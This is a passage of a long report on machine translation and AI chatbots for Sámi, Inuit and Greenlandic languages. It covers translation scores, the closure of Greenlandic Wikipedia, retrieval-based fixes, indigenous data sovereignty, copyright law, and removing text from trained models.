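| The same, after training on the 25,106 pairs | 28.3 | 14.9 | 42.0 | 23.1 |

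MADLAD-400, a translation model from Google, included Northern Sámi in its original training. Training on the language doesn't guarantee a good result, because TranslateGemma, a newer Google translation model, was also trained on it and did no better than the general-purpose Gemma 3. Gemma 3's score depends heavily on how its output tokens are selected. It scored zero in both translation directions when the most probable token was always used, and it reached the scores in the table only when tokens were sampled at random from the likely ones. Depending on this setting, a quick trial could therefore suggest that Gemma 3 can't translate Northern Sámi at all or that it translates it poorly.

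The extra training raised MADLAD's Sámi score by more than 17 points on general text but by only about five on news. The general test text came from the same collection as the training text, unlike the news. Medical advice would differ even more from that collection, so even the trained model could do considerably worse than 28.3 on the parent's question.

BLEU scores don't show which kind of error a model made. A translation that drops a "not" keeps most of its score, while a correct one loses much of its score if its word endings differ from the reference. Elsner and Needle treat scores in the 20s as potentially useful and those in the 30s as generally understandable with some errors. Even by that rough standard, MADLAD's Northern Sámi translations are not reliable enough for a reader to trust a dose without checking it.

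### The 2026 translation competition

A larger test of current commercial models took place in the summer of 2026. The Conference on Machine Translation's translation competition, announced in February (WMT 2026), included English to Northern Sámi for the first time. The Sámi AI Lab had worked with a research group at the University of Tartu to get the language added. Participants had two weeks to translate unseen documents, including news, social media posts and transcripts of spoken dialogue. People were to judge the translations, and the organizers decided not to release preliminary automatic scores, which in other years had circulated before the human ones.

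According to a reference in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models, the organizers' findings came out in October. They are the place to look for a human ranking of the systems. Papers by the participants show how hard it was to prepare for a language that few of them could check.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that covered all 23 language pairs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each translated a document eight times, with instructions to improve on the previous version each time. Gemini then compared the versions in pairs and chose a winner. The researchers had tested Gemini as a judge only on Chinese and Russian. Out of eight translations, it picked the one that people rated highest 20 percent of the time in Chinese and 36 percent in Russian, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.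 How well it chose in Northern Sámi is unknown. If Gemini gets a Sámi word wrong when translating, it may well make the same mistake when judging and choose the version with the error.

*Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an entry in a related contest for programs that grade translations. None of its authors speaks Northern Sámi. For practice data, they treated 1,000 segments of Sámi text as correct and damaged another 1,000 with wrong punctuation, missing or random words and stray bits of English. They say this is "nowhere near equivalent" to real data. A person who knows no Sámi could spot some of these errors, such as the English. The practice data did not include fluent sentences with the opposite meaning, which are more dangerous.

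*Pterodactyl*'s problem will become more common, because developers now rely on models to grade translations. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere reports that older automatic measures no longer agree well with human judgment, so it had a GPT-5.6 model grade its translations of the WMT documents. The model scored accuracy and fluency separately, which is useful for Arctic languages because a single score can hide that a fluent translation is wrong.

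### The complaint about gibberish

Users' statements are more immediate but hard to check. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab complained to Baker in October 2026 about ChatGPT's gibberish in Inuktitut. Mehdi blames the way ChatGPT was built, saying it "took Inuit data without consent or without consulting the communities". Baker writes, more mildly, that the output of mainstream chatbots isn't always helpful.

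Mehdi may be right about the output, but the statement includes no example and doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT produced it or how often. GPT-3's results in 2023 fit the complaint, but they don't show how a model from late 2026 performs. The Northern Sámi scores are for a different language and smaller models. To settle the question, speakers would have to rate a few hundred answers from a named version, in both syllabics and Latin letters, without knowing which system wrote them. Heritage Lab makes a rival tool, so someone else should run the test.

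Mehdi's explanation is weaker than the complaint. A model learns the same thing from a sentence whether or not its owner agreed to the use, so missing consent can't by itself cause gibberish. Gibberish can result from not consulting speakers, who might have told the developers which texts were bad translations and whether the model's answers made sense before the public saw them. Up Here reports that the Nunavut government hired speakers to do this kind of check on Microsoft's Inuktitut translator.

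A single-purpose translation tool for Greenlandic has had a better reception. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) quotes Masaana Egede, editor-in-chief of the newspaper Sermitsiaq, who had believed that a computer could never learn Greenlandic. The firm MediaCatch persuaded the newspaper to try, and Egede was delighted with the result. This is the opinion of a customer who helped bring the tool about, and the article reports no test scores. But Egede can read Greenlandic, so the opinion is much better evidence than an outsider's impression that the text looks right.

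### How the Greenlandic Wikipedia closed

Volunteers write and check the articles in each language edition of Wikipedia. The Greenlandic edition never had enough volunteers. Only one or two Greenlandic users contributed over two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), which gives the official reasons for closing the edition.

People who didn't speak Greenlandic supplied much of the text on Greenlandic Wikipedia, using experimental translation programs at first and later tools such as Google Translate. The results were often nonsense. Eurac Research, drawing on a 2025 report from MIT, lists meaningless words, grammatical errors and factual absurdities. Many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it. Wikipedia normally relies on readers to fix the errors they notice, but this had stopped working because the people adding the pages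 couldn't read them.

Kenneth Wehr tried to rescue the site. He appears to be the person Meta-Wiki describes as the site's only active administrator, who has academic expertise in Greenlandic and had to keep finding and deleting machine-written articles. A translation program can produce these articles faster than anyone can read them.

On September 12, 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible, and it had barely grown in five years. The committee also cited the risk of harm to the language and a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It ordered the remaining content moved to the Incubator, where volunteers try out editions in new languages, so that a future community could start from it.

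Bad machine translation was one of several reasons the Greenlandic edition closed. Twenty active Greenlandic writers could have removed the nonsense, and an edition without any writers might have closed anyway. People can also do this kind of damage without machine translation. Elsner and Needle recall that an American teenager, who apparently meant to help, wrote a large share of the articles on Scots Wikipedia in bad Scots. Translation programs let people do the same in a language they don't know at all.

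### From a model's error to the next model's training

A web page with errors can harm more people than its own readers. A web crawler copies the page, a developer puts the copy into a training set, and the next model learns the errors and repeats them on more pages. For Greenlandic, the evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

The committee's decision shows that translation programs produced nonsense and that people published it. Wikipedia text is also well known to go into training sets, including the small-language collections in FineWeb2. But we can only guess whether a particular chatbot was trained on the worst Greenlandic pages, how many it was trained on, and whether they made its Greenlandic worse. Companies rarely publish the text they train on, and a model trained on little good Greenlandic text would make mistakes even without those pages.

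Sälevä and Lignos provide the closest thing to an experiment. They trained MADLAD on the 25,106 human sentence pairs and on another 462,756 pairs in which people wrote the Sámi and a rule-based program translated it into Finnish. The machine-made Finnish was therefore text the model learned to produce when translating into Finnish, but only its input when translating into Sámi.

| Training of MADLAD-400 10B | Into Sámi, general | Into Finnish, general |
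|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 10.8 | 25.7 |
| Human pairs only | 28.3 | 42.0 |
| Human and machine-made pairs | 22.4 | 19.0 |

Training the model to write machine-made Finnish made it worse at Finnish than it had been with no extra training. Training it to read machine-made Finnish and write human Sámi still helped, though less than training on the human pairs alone. This is what one would expect if models pick up the faults of machine text mainly when they learn to write it, as they do when trained on Greenlandic Wikipedia pages. The comparison has limits, however. The model went through the mixed set once but the human set three times, and a smaller version of MADLAD hardly changed when trained on the mixed set. Also, no one trained a model on its own output.

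A small language is more exposed to such text than a large one. A million machine-written words would make up 2.3 percent of the Northern Sámi text if somebody added them to the 42.2 million words that Norway's national library has collected. If they were in Skolt Sámi, for which the library has 1.2 million words, they would make up 45 percent. A simple model shows what could follow. Let *a* be the error rate of a model trained only on good text, *m* the share of the training text that the previous model wrote, and *E* that model's error rate. If models reproduce the errors in their training text in proportion, then

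next error rate = a + m × E

If this repeats with the same *m*, the error rate settles at a / (1 − m). With *a* at 5 percent, that is 5.1 percent for Northern Sámi and 9.2 percent for Skolt Sámi. On these assumptions, the loop nearly doubles the error rate in Skolt Sámi but doesn't lead to collapse, which would require *m* to approach 100 percent. The actual rate may be lower if developers filter out some bad pages, or higher if people who can't read the language publish the worst output along with the best.

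Models can still train on a website's text after the site closes. Old crawls still contain the Greenlandic pages, and the Incubator is public too. Machine text also returns through translations that people have corrected. For the 2026 translation competition, WMT encouraged translators to prepare the reference translations by correcting machine drafts. A careful translator will fix the mistakes but may leave phrasing that no Sámi writer would have chosen.

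### What could make answers more reliable

The best direct evidence is for letting the model look things up. Giving GPT-3 a dictionary raised its BLEU score in Inuktitut from 0.44 to 13.29 without any training. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) reports a similar approach for eleven languages of India. For each sentence, a search program finds translated sentences that share words with it, giving more weight to rare words, and passes them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. The system had the best BLEU score in nine of 19 tasks, by small margins. It worked better when the examples came from the same kind of text as the sentence.

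The search would be harder in Inuktitut, because its words take so many forms that a program looking for identical words will often find none. The program would have to compare parts of words instead, and splitting words isn't fully reliable. Elsner and Needle took 448 test words from the dictionary, and the splitting program gave a usable analysis for only 219. The failures were often due to differences in spelling or dialect.

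For the fever medicine, the chatbot could find a leaflet that a health service has published in Inuktitut and quote the relevant passage word for word. It shouldn't translate anything. Quoting avoids invented words and wrong doses as long as the leaflet is correct and the chatbot finds the right one. But for many questions in the smaller Sámi languages, there is probably no published text to quote. Stories and customs also need a label with the people and place they come from, so that the chatbot can include this in its answer.

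A rule-based grammar checker marks any word that it can't build from known parts. Greenland's Language Secretariat and the groups in Tromsø already have the grammar rules that such a program needs. It should catch many invented words, and could have helped the Greenlandic Wikipedia's administrator find bad pages. It would miss a wrong dose in a grammatical sentence, and it may reject correct words from a dialect that its rules don't cover. If a chatbot rewrote every word that the checker rejected, it would gradually push users toward the standard dialect.

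A chatbot can also answer in a majority language. This would probably help, since MADLAD scored more than twice as high translating from Sámi into Finnish as from Finnish into Sámi, although BLEU scores for two languages aren't strictly comparable. Many Sámi speakers read Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish well and could judge such an answer better than one in broken Sámi. But the model may still have misinterpreted the question, and a fluent Norwegian answer would hide the error. The chatbot should therefore begin by repeating the question in Norwegian so that the user can check the interpretation. An English answer is useless to a parent in Nunavut who reads only Inuktitut, and a general policy of answering in majority languages would discourage other users from writing to chatbots in their own language.

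That leaves admitting ignorance. Sherbert says that generative AI is designed to give an answer and probably won't tell users when it doesn't know something. When it should do so depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and the model is right with probability *p*, answering is better than staying silent only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold for answering is 50 percent when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, as might be the case for a song title. It rises to 95 percent when the harm is 19 times as great as the good, as it might be for a child's medicine.

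*p* is hard to know. It can't be read from the model's token probabilities, because a wrong phrase can be very likely if it is common. GPT-3 wrote "currently unknown" for 23 of the 437 word parts it had to define, but that phrase was in its instructions, and the model probably just copied it. It gave the wrong meaning of *vik* without expressing any doubt. Developers could estimate *p* for each language and subject by having speakers check a sample of answers, then set the chatbot to decline where too many are wrong.

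A model can make mistakes even when writing "I don't know" in Inuktitut. An Inuktitut speaker can write that message once, with the telephone number of the nearest health center, and the chatbot can show it unchanged.

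## Who controls the text, and by what right

Nearly every way of making a chatbot safer in Inuktitut or Northern Sámi needs more text from speakers of the language, such as leaflets to quote, dictionaries to search or threats that speakers have labeled. Sámi and Inuit organizations say that the decision to hand over such text is theirs. This claim is called data sovereignty, meaning that a people decides how others collect, use and share data from or about it, including text in its language. The claims and most of the agreements come from the Arctic, but the best-known licence is Māori, and what engineers know about removing text from a trained model comes mostly from work in English.

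### Principles written for researchers

First Nations in Canada drew up OCAP, the oldest of the main sets of principles, in 1998 in connection with a national health survey. The name stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, much as a person owns personal information. It controls research at every stage, can see the data wherever they are, and either keeps them itself or chooses who does. Possession has the most practical force because a company can't train on a file it never received, while a promise about how it will use a file is hard to check. First Nations and Inuit are separate peoples, so OCAP covers Gwich'in and Northern Tutchone but not Inuktitut.

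The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of indigenous researchers and data specialists, released the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It is a response to the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A word list of an endangered language can meet all four FAIR criteria without benefiting the language's speakers. CARE is meant for indigenous peoples everywhere and covers data about their lands, their individual members and each people as a whole, including oral histories and stories.

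The Saami Council's *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* applies CARE to the Sámi. The council, an association of Sámi organizations from Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, adopted the principles at a meeting in Hetta, Finland, in April 2024. They are meant to let the Sámi and their representative institutions control and administer data that they have helped to produce. Three of the five points concern research data: Sámi communities should benefit from it collectively, researchers and archives must uphold Sámi rights when they process it, and ethical principles should guide every stage of its handling. The other two points are wider. In them the council claims both authority over "their data" and ownership of it for the Sámi people and its institutions, without using the word "research".

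The Canadian Inuit organization Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami published a research strategy in 2018. One of its five priorities is for Inuit to access, own and control the data that others gather on the Inuit population, wildlife and environment. The other four are Inuit governance of research, ethical conduct, funding that follows Inuit priorities, and the capacity to do research in the Inuit homeland. The strategy came out four years before ChatGPT and is aimed mainly at visiting scientists who leave with the results.

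In principle, CARE applies to a Sámi story on a web page, and SODA's two wider points arguably do too. OCAP and the Inuit strategy fit this case less well. None of them can stop a crawler, because they work only when researchers need something from the people they study. A scientist in Nunavut needs a territorial research licence, and an interviewer anywhere needs someone willing to talk. Ethics boards and funders can also require CARE or OCAP. A company that copies web pages needs no permit or interview, so a community has no chance to refuse.

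Sámi politicians have begun to claim ownership of more than research data. In July 2025 Silje Karine Muotka, president of the Norwegian Sámi Parliament, claimed ownership of intellectual property for indigenous peoples in a speech to the UN's expert body on indigenous rights (*Presideantta 1. sáhkavuorru EMRIP 18. sešuvnnas*). The claim included traditional knowledge, cultural expressions and data, and with ownership came "the right to say no". That would cover much published text, but most of the speech's examples were missing statistics on Sámi children in child welfare, elderly patients and racism. Muotka also said that many Sámi are skeptical of such statistics because others could use them to stigmatize Sámi people. The parliament had begun to explore its own rules, inspired by OCAP, but was "still in the early stages".

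The Sámi Parliament of Norway already has a working procedure for health research. A project needs collective Sámi consent as well as the consent of each participant, and an expert committee decides on applications for collective consent. The committee handled two applications in November 2025 and three in January 2026, according to the parliament's *Sametingsrådets beretning om virksomhet mars 2026* (2026), and there is now a body to hear appeals. A similar committee could judge requests to train models on Sámi text. A few people can manage five applications in ten weeks, but they couldn't consider thousands of books and web pages one by one, so they would have to decide on whole collections.

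### What the law adds

Under Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, indigenous peoples have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in it. Article 31 fits a collection of Sámi stories better than the research principles do. A supporter of open text could just as well cite Article 13, which covers the right to revitalize, use, develop and pass on indigenous languages.

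The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is not a binding treaty. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark voted for it, Russia abstained, and Canada and the United States voted against it, though both later endorsed it. Canada passed an act in 2021 to bring federal law into line with the declaration, but that act places duties on the government, not on companies that copy web pages. The declaration also relies on free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people can agree or refuse beforehand, without pressure and knowing what it is agreeing to. In Norway, writing such consent into law is still a political demand. It is among the goals listed in Norske Samers Riksforbund's *Mánočalbmi-erklæringen*, the platform on which three groups govern the Norwegian Sámi Parliament from 2025 to 2029.

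Copyright is binding, but it protects only works, such as a novel, an article or a dictionary as its author wrote it. It doesn't cover a word, a case ending or the fact that *guolli* means "fish". A company that trained a model in Northern Sámi using only licensed books and books out of copyright would owe the language's speakers nothing under copyright law.

Copyright belongs to an author or publisher, and in Europe it normally ends 70 years after the author's death. The Norwegian linguist Konrad Nielsen compiled a large Sámi dictionary from what speakers told him, but legally it was his work, not theirs. He died in 1953, so copyright in the volumes he wrote alone expired at the end of 2023, and anyone may now train models on them. The Sámi Parliament of Norway has helped pay to update an app that searches the dictionary, according to its *Sametingsrådets beretning om virksomhet juni 2026*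 (2026). Norwegian law also excludes statutes, court decisions and most official statements from copyright. Much of the Sámi text that developers use is administrative, so copyright gives nobody control over a large part of it.

Where copyright does apply, a 2019 EU directive makes exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Article 3 lets universities, libraries and similar institutions copy works to mine them for research, provided they can lawfully read them, and authors can't forbid it. Article 4 lets anyone else mine text for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. On the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, for example a file on the website with instructions for crawlers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

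A Sámi newspaper in Sweden or Finland can therefore opt out for its own articles, but no Sámi body can opt out for the whole language. An opt-out also does little about copies that crawlers made earlier, and it doesn't bind a university that mines the newspaper for research. Norway follows many EU rules through a separate agreement, on its own timetable, and Greenland is outside the EU. Many of the largest chatbots come from the United States, where courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use". In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but did not allow it to keep a library of pirated ones.

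Canada is still debating whether to create any copyright exception. Google has lobbied for one, and News Media Canada, which represents newspaper publishers, has asked the government not to create it. Nunatsiaq News' *‘The theft is blatant’* (2026) reports that the national AI strategy of summer 2026, with more than $2 billion in funding, does not address copyright.

The same article shows how little copyright may help a northern publisher, even where no copyright exception applies. A website called We-News presents Leah Qammaniq as an Inuk journalist who grew up in the North and covers Nunavut, but Qammaniq is one of 121 AI "journalists" that the site uses to repackage other outlets' reporting, in this case from CBC North, Nunavut News and Nunatsiaq News. An AI-generated picture of the Kivalliq Games in Chesterfield Inlet showed them outdoors, although the only outdoor event was the walrus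 pull. A company in Hong Kong owns the site, and its hosting provider is in France. When Nunatsiaq News wrote to the contact address, the message bounced.

Paul Deegan, the president of News Media Canada, calls this theft on an industrial scale. According to Deegan, a lawsuit is the only remedy, but many publishers can't afford one and would struggle to serve papers abroad. If a publisher did win, the site's owner could start another site. A publisher might also lose, because copyright protects an article's wording but not the news in it, so a thorough rewrite may be lawful. Opting out of training might not have helped, because a finished model can rewrite an article it never trained on.

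The invented byline is a separate harm that has little to do with copyright law. Readers who trust Qammaniq because they expect an Inuk reporter to know Nunavut are trusting a program that got the Games wrong. The article doesn't mention any stories in Inuktitut, but the same method would work in that language once a model can write it well enough.

### Who holds the text in practice

Because the law leaves much unsettled, control of the text depends mostly on agreements. Their published terms often lack detail. The cells marked "not known" in the table below cover what a community would most want to know before signing an agreement.

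| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who consents | Who may train on it | If consent ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunavut and Microsoft | Public documents, with copies at Microsoft | The government of Nunavut | Microsoft, and others where the documents are freely available | Not known |
| Kopinor and the National Library of Norway | The library | Kopinor, for authors and publishers | The library, for Norwegian and Sámi models | Not known for models already trained |
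| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | The people who recorded their speech, then Te Hiku | Projects that Te Hiku approves | Te Hiku can refuse further access |
| FLAIR | Not known; the community curates the dataset | The community | FLAIR, for tools in that language | Not known |
| Heritage Lab | Not known | Community members helped make the tool | Heritage Lab | Not known |

Microsoft trained its Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun translator on large numbers of public documents. According to Up Here, northerners who work with AI saw it as an obvious drawback that the government had handed its data to a big technology company. This complaint is only partly convincing. The legislature's debates were already free to download, so Microsoft could have used them without asking. The government's scarcer contribution was the work of the speakers it hired to check the translations. It could have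 asked for something in return, such as the right to reuse the corrections in its own tools.

It is also unclear whether the government was the right body to consent, since it represents all residents of Nunavut, not only Inuit, and people in northern Quebec and Labrador also speak Inuktitut. When Google added Inuktut to its translator, it took advice from Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit across Canada, but taking advice is not the same as asking permission.

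In Norway, Kopinor licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers. In December 2025 it made an agreement with the National Library, which develops the Borealis models, that covers the training of Norwegian and Sámi models. The agreement saves the library from having to find the author of every book. Norwegian law can also extend such agreements to authors who aren't members. For Sámi text this may be the only practical way to license old books, whose authors or heirs are often hard to trace.

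Kopinor represents copyright holders, who are not the same group as the Sámi. A Norwegian linguist who published a grammar of South Sámi has a say, but an elder whose stories an anthropologist printed in 1950 may not. The National Library could also ask the Sámi Parliament, whose governing groups, Norske Samers Riksforbund and its partners, list cooperation with the library on Sámi language models among their aims. The library has money for these models in the state budget.

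Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, went much further. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record sentences and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build a speech recognition system. It refused to give the recordings to companies that wanted them. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people who gave them, without claiming ownership. It decides case by case who may use them and requires that the benefits return to Māori. This makes the recordings a community-governed dataset, meaning that the community they come from, or a body it has chosen, decides who can access them and how they are used.

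The licence covers only Te Hiku's recordings. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the internet, and Te Hiku could only object. A Sámi or Inuit licence would have the same limit. It would work best for material that isn't online yet, such as new recordings, archive tapes and labeled examples of abuse, which is also the material developers lack most.

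FLAIR, short for First Languages AI Reality, is building datasets of this kind. The indigenous scientists Caroline and Michael Running Wolf lead it from Simon Fraser University in Canada. It works with the Gwich'in of the Northwest Territories and with three peoples outside the Arctic (SFU News, *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages*, 2026). Community members and language experts first develop a curriculum, and the community then curates recordings with matching text. FLAIR trains a model for speech recognition and other tools only after these steps.

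This order gives the community two chances to stop before any training begins, but it is slow. Transcribing an hour of audio by hand can take up to 40 hours, according to SFU News, and requires someone who already knows the language. At that rate, 100 hours of Gwich'in would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. People who do that much work have good reason to care who gets the transcripts. Canada's AI strategy, which omits copyright, lists FLAIR under its support for indigenous-led projects.

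Other northern projects have published less about their terms. Baker reports that Heritage Lab made its Inuktitut translation tool with community members. That is a sign of consultation, but it doesn't settle who would own the data if the company were sold. Nadlii is a nonprofit whose directors include the former Gwitchin chief Dana Tizya-Tramm. Indigenous leadership makes misuse less likely, but directors change, so a written rule is still useful.

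### Open text or closed text

Speakers gain a lot from open text. NorMistral learned to translate into Northern Sámi from about 40 million words, most of which its developers could simply download. Researchers could use a dictionary to improve GPT-3's Inuktitut because the dictionary was online. Closed text would also have kept out small developers. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit, is building a translation tool for learners and told Baker that AI's potential to help more people learn Inuktitut is "enormous". One person probably can't negotiate with a government for a year, as a company like Microsoft can.

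The Norwegian Sámi Parliament has used this argument itself. In spring 2026 it helped organize an event on AI at the UN's forum on indigenous issues. It wanted to highlight that indigenous peoples are often missing from the data that new AI systems learn from, which it expects to make future health services less accurate and more unequal. It also gave the Sámi AI Lab 50,000 kroner to buy translations of Northern Sámi text for the 2026 translation competition. The competition's organizers usually publish such texts afterward, so the parliament probably paid to put more Sámi text into circulation. This is compatible with Muotka's speech, since a people's control over its text includes the right to give some of it away.

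Opponents of open text object that a company can download text that Inuit translators wrote, train a model on it and sell the result back to Nunavut. If the company's translation software is good, Heritage Lab may lose its customers, and a company in another country would then make the decisions about the language's main tool. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab told Baker that communities "weren't given a choice" about having their language in these systems. His complaint holds even if they would have agreed, because they could have set conditions.

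The other argument for controlling text is misuse, though control protects particular stories and people much better than it protects the language as a whole. Some text should never have been public, such as stories that a family or a region tells only at certain times, or interviews in which half the village can recognize the speaker. Open text also helps people who want to forge letters in Greenlandic or invent an Inuk reporter, but closing it is a weak defense because a forger needs only ordinary fluent Greenlandic, which a model can learn from news and official documents.

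Refusal also gives a small people little bargaining power. If a company trains a model on ten trillion words, losing all 42.2 million words of Northern Sámi that the National Library has collected would remove 0.0004 percent of its text. The company would hardly notice, but Sámi speakers would get a worse chatbot. Even a partial refusal, by every site in the library's general web collection, would remove around 17 million of those words. Public buyers have more leverage. Norwegian municipalities with duties toward Sámi speakers can refuse to buy a chatbot unless its maker accepts Sámi terms for the text.

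Access should depend on the kind of text. Laws, public health leaflets and parliamentary debates do the most good when everyone can use them. News and novels belong to people who write for a living, and those writers should be paid. Recordings of elders, traditional stories and anything about identifiable people should stay under local control, and requests to use them should be refused by default. Labeled threats and insults should also be kept in a closed collection, partly because test questions lose their value once developers have trained models on them.

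The Norwegian Sámi Parliament hasn't yet drawn such a line. In their platform, its governing groups set the goal of AI that communicates well in the Sámi languages, depicts Sámi culture correctly and benefits all Sámi. They also promise to bring a case on Sámi AI, including questions of principle, before the plenary. The parliament's council then started a project to prepare a strategy. It advertised a position with a deadline of January 12, 2026, and met the Sámi AI Lab on February 3 to hear the lab's expectations. In its report for the period up to May 20, the parliament describes the strategy as unfinished. It is unclear whether the promised debate has taken place since then, and no decision from it has turned up. Developers who want to ask the parliament for permission therefore still don't know what it would require.

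### Who can say yes for a people

A developer who wants consent to use Northern Sámi text has to find someone who can give it. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have an elected Sámi parliament, but Russia recognizes none. The three parliaments cooperate in the Sámi Parliamentary Council, while the Saami Council brings together associations, including some from Russia. Neither council has any legal power over text. The Saami Council suspended formal relations with its Russian members in 2022, and its list of publications, *Other documents*, has SODA in Northern Sámi, English and Norwegian but not in Russian or Finnish. SODA therefore makes a claim on behalf of Kildin Sámi speakers, nearly all of whom live in Russia, in languages that many of them don't read.

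A recent research project shows how the Sámi parliaments handle requests for consent. Researchers from Finland, Sweden and Norway asked the Sámi Parliamentary Council about consent for a study of law, climate change and tourism in Arctic national parks. According to the Sámi Parliament of Norway, the council told them to formally obtain free, prior and informed consent from the local communities affected, including the Sámi parliaments.

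Requiring the affected community's consent is workable for a national park, where that community is the people who live nearby. The community affected by a collection of Northern Sámi web pages is everyone who speaks the language, in three countries. If every body asked has to agree, the rule can become an unintended ban. If each body would approve a given project with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all approve is 41 percent with four bodies (0.8⁴) and 7 percent with twelve. If one body's approval is enough, a developer can go to the most willing one, and Norway's Sámi Parliament could in effect decide about text by Sámi authors in Finland.

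Northern Sámi speakers outnumber all the others, so a joint Sámi body could approve the use of Skolt Sámi recordings by majority vote, against the wishes of the few hundred people whose grandparents are on the tapes. Text closely tied to particular people should probably require their consent, whatever any parliament decides. An author can consent to the use of a novel, and a family or village to the use of its stories. The three parliaments could decide together on large general collections, by a majority that includes representatives of the language concerned. No law requires any of this, but a library or university could adopt these rules now.

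Individual and collective consent can also conflict. A Lule Sámi journalist may want chatbots to learn from her articles so that her children can use one in their own language. A strict reading of SODA's claim that the people own "their data" would let an institution overrule her. Copyright law would leave the decision to her, which seems right. Collective ownership would be hard to defend as self-determination if it gave Sámi writers less say over their own work than Norwegian writers have.

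Inuit also face the question of who controls the text, but across a larger area. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami represents Inuit in Canada, and the Inuit Circumpolar Council represents those in Alaska, Canada, Greenland and Chukotka. Greenland has its own government and language secretariat, so a developer of a Greenlandic model at least knows whom to approach first.

### Taking text back out of a model

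Consent means little if nobody can withdraw it. Deleting a text from a collection is easy. An older agreement between Kopinor and the National Library put scanned books online for readers in Norway, and authors and publishers can have a book taken down. A trained model contains no such file to delete. During training, the developers' software changes the model's parameters a little after each batch of text:

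θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × g(θₜ, xₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters at step *t*, *xₜ* for the text in that step, *g* for the direction in which the prediction errors on that text grow fastest, and η for a small step size. Because of the minus sign, the parameters move the other way and the errors shrink. If an author withdraws the text from step 5, the developers can't remove its effect just by reversing the change from that step, because step 6 and every later step started from parameters that step 5 had altered.

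There is a strict definition of successful removal. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full collection and *x* the withdrawn text. A removal procedure *U* succeeds if

U(A(D), x) has the same distribution as A(D without x)

Under this definition, nobody could tell the repaired model from one that had never seen the text. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance and never produces exactly the same model twice. The sure way to meet it is to retrain without *x*, which may take days for a small Sámi model but is far too expensive to do for a flagship chatbot whenever an author objects.

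Methods that need less computing train the finished model to do badly on the withdrawn text, or to answer as if it had never seen it. They can stop a chatbot from reciting a poem, but they can also damage its knowledge of similar text, which is most of what it knows in a small language. The removal may also be superficial, since a text that seems gone can come back when someone compresses the model or trains it a little further. Most of these experiments use English, so how well the methods work in Skolt Sámi is unknown.

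Withdrawing a text from training data matters more in a small language, both to the developer and to the writer. A 50,000-word novel would be about 4 percent of the 1.2 million words of Skolt Sámi in the National Library's count, but only 0.0002 percent of the Bokmål. Losing the novel would hurt a Skolt Sámi model more, but the novelist also has more reason to worry about leaving it in. Developers repeat scarce text during training, which makes models more likely to memorize it. A chatbot is therefore more likely to reproduce a Skolt Sámi writer's sentences word for word than those of a Norwegian writer of equal fame.

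Courts disagree on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized, and that the text-mining exception didn't cover this. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it had learned from. If the Munich view prevails, a Sámi author would have a claim against the maker of a model that can reproduce their text, but not if the text only slightly improved the model's grammar.

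Developers can avoid much of the problem if they plan for withdrawal before they train. They can train the main model on permanently open text and use community text only to train an adapter, stored in a separate file. If the community withdraws its text, the developers delete the adapter, and the main model is unchanged. They can also leave the text out of training and let the chatbot look it up. Removing a text from the search collection then takes effect immediately. The community could keep that collection on its own server, which would satisfy OCAP's possession principle. However, a model that only looks up Inuktitut stories doesn't learn Inuktitut from them.

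Speakers can't withdraw a text from a model once its developer has published the parameters, because anyone may have downloaded them and no agreement with the developer can call those copies back. Yet these open-weight models also give speakers the most independence, since communities can run and adapt them without a foreign company. If a model stays on the developer's servers, a contract can at least require the developer to delete the text from its collection within a month, leave it out of every later training run and retire the old model within a year. Companies replace their models about that often anyway, so the last requirement would be a small burden.

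## How to test safety when few people can judge the answers

Few people can read a chatbot's answer in Northern Sámi and say whether it is dangerous, harmless or nonsense. This makes it hard to test safety the way developers can in English, where they can write thousands of prompts, hire raters and use a judge model to grade the answers the raters don't get to. No finished safety test seems to exist in any Sámi or Inuit language. The evidence on testing methods comes from Norwegian, Arabic and other languages with far more speakers, so conclusions about Arctic languages have to be inferred from it.

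### The nearest tests

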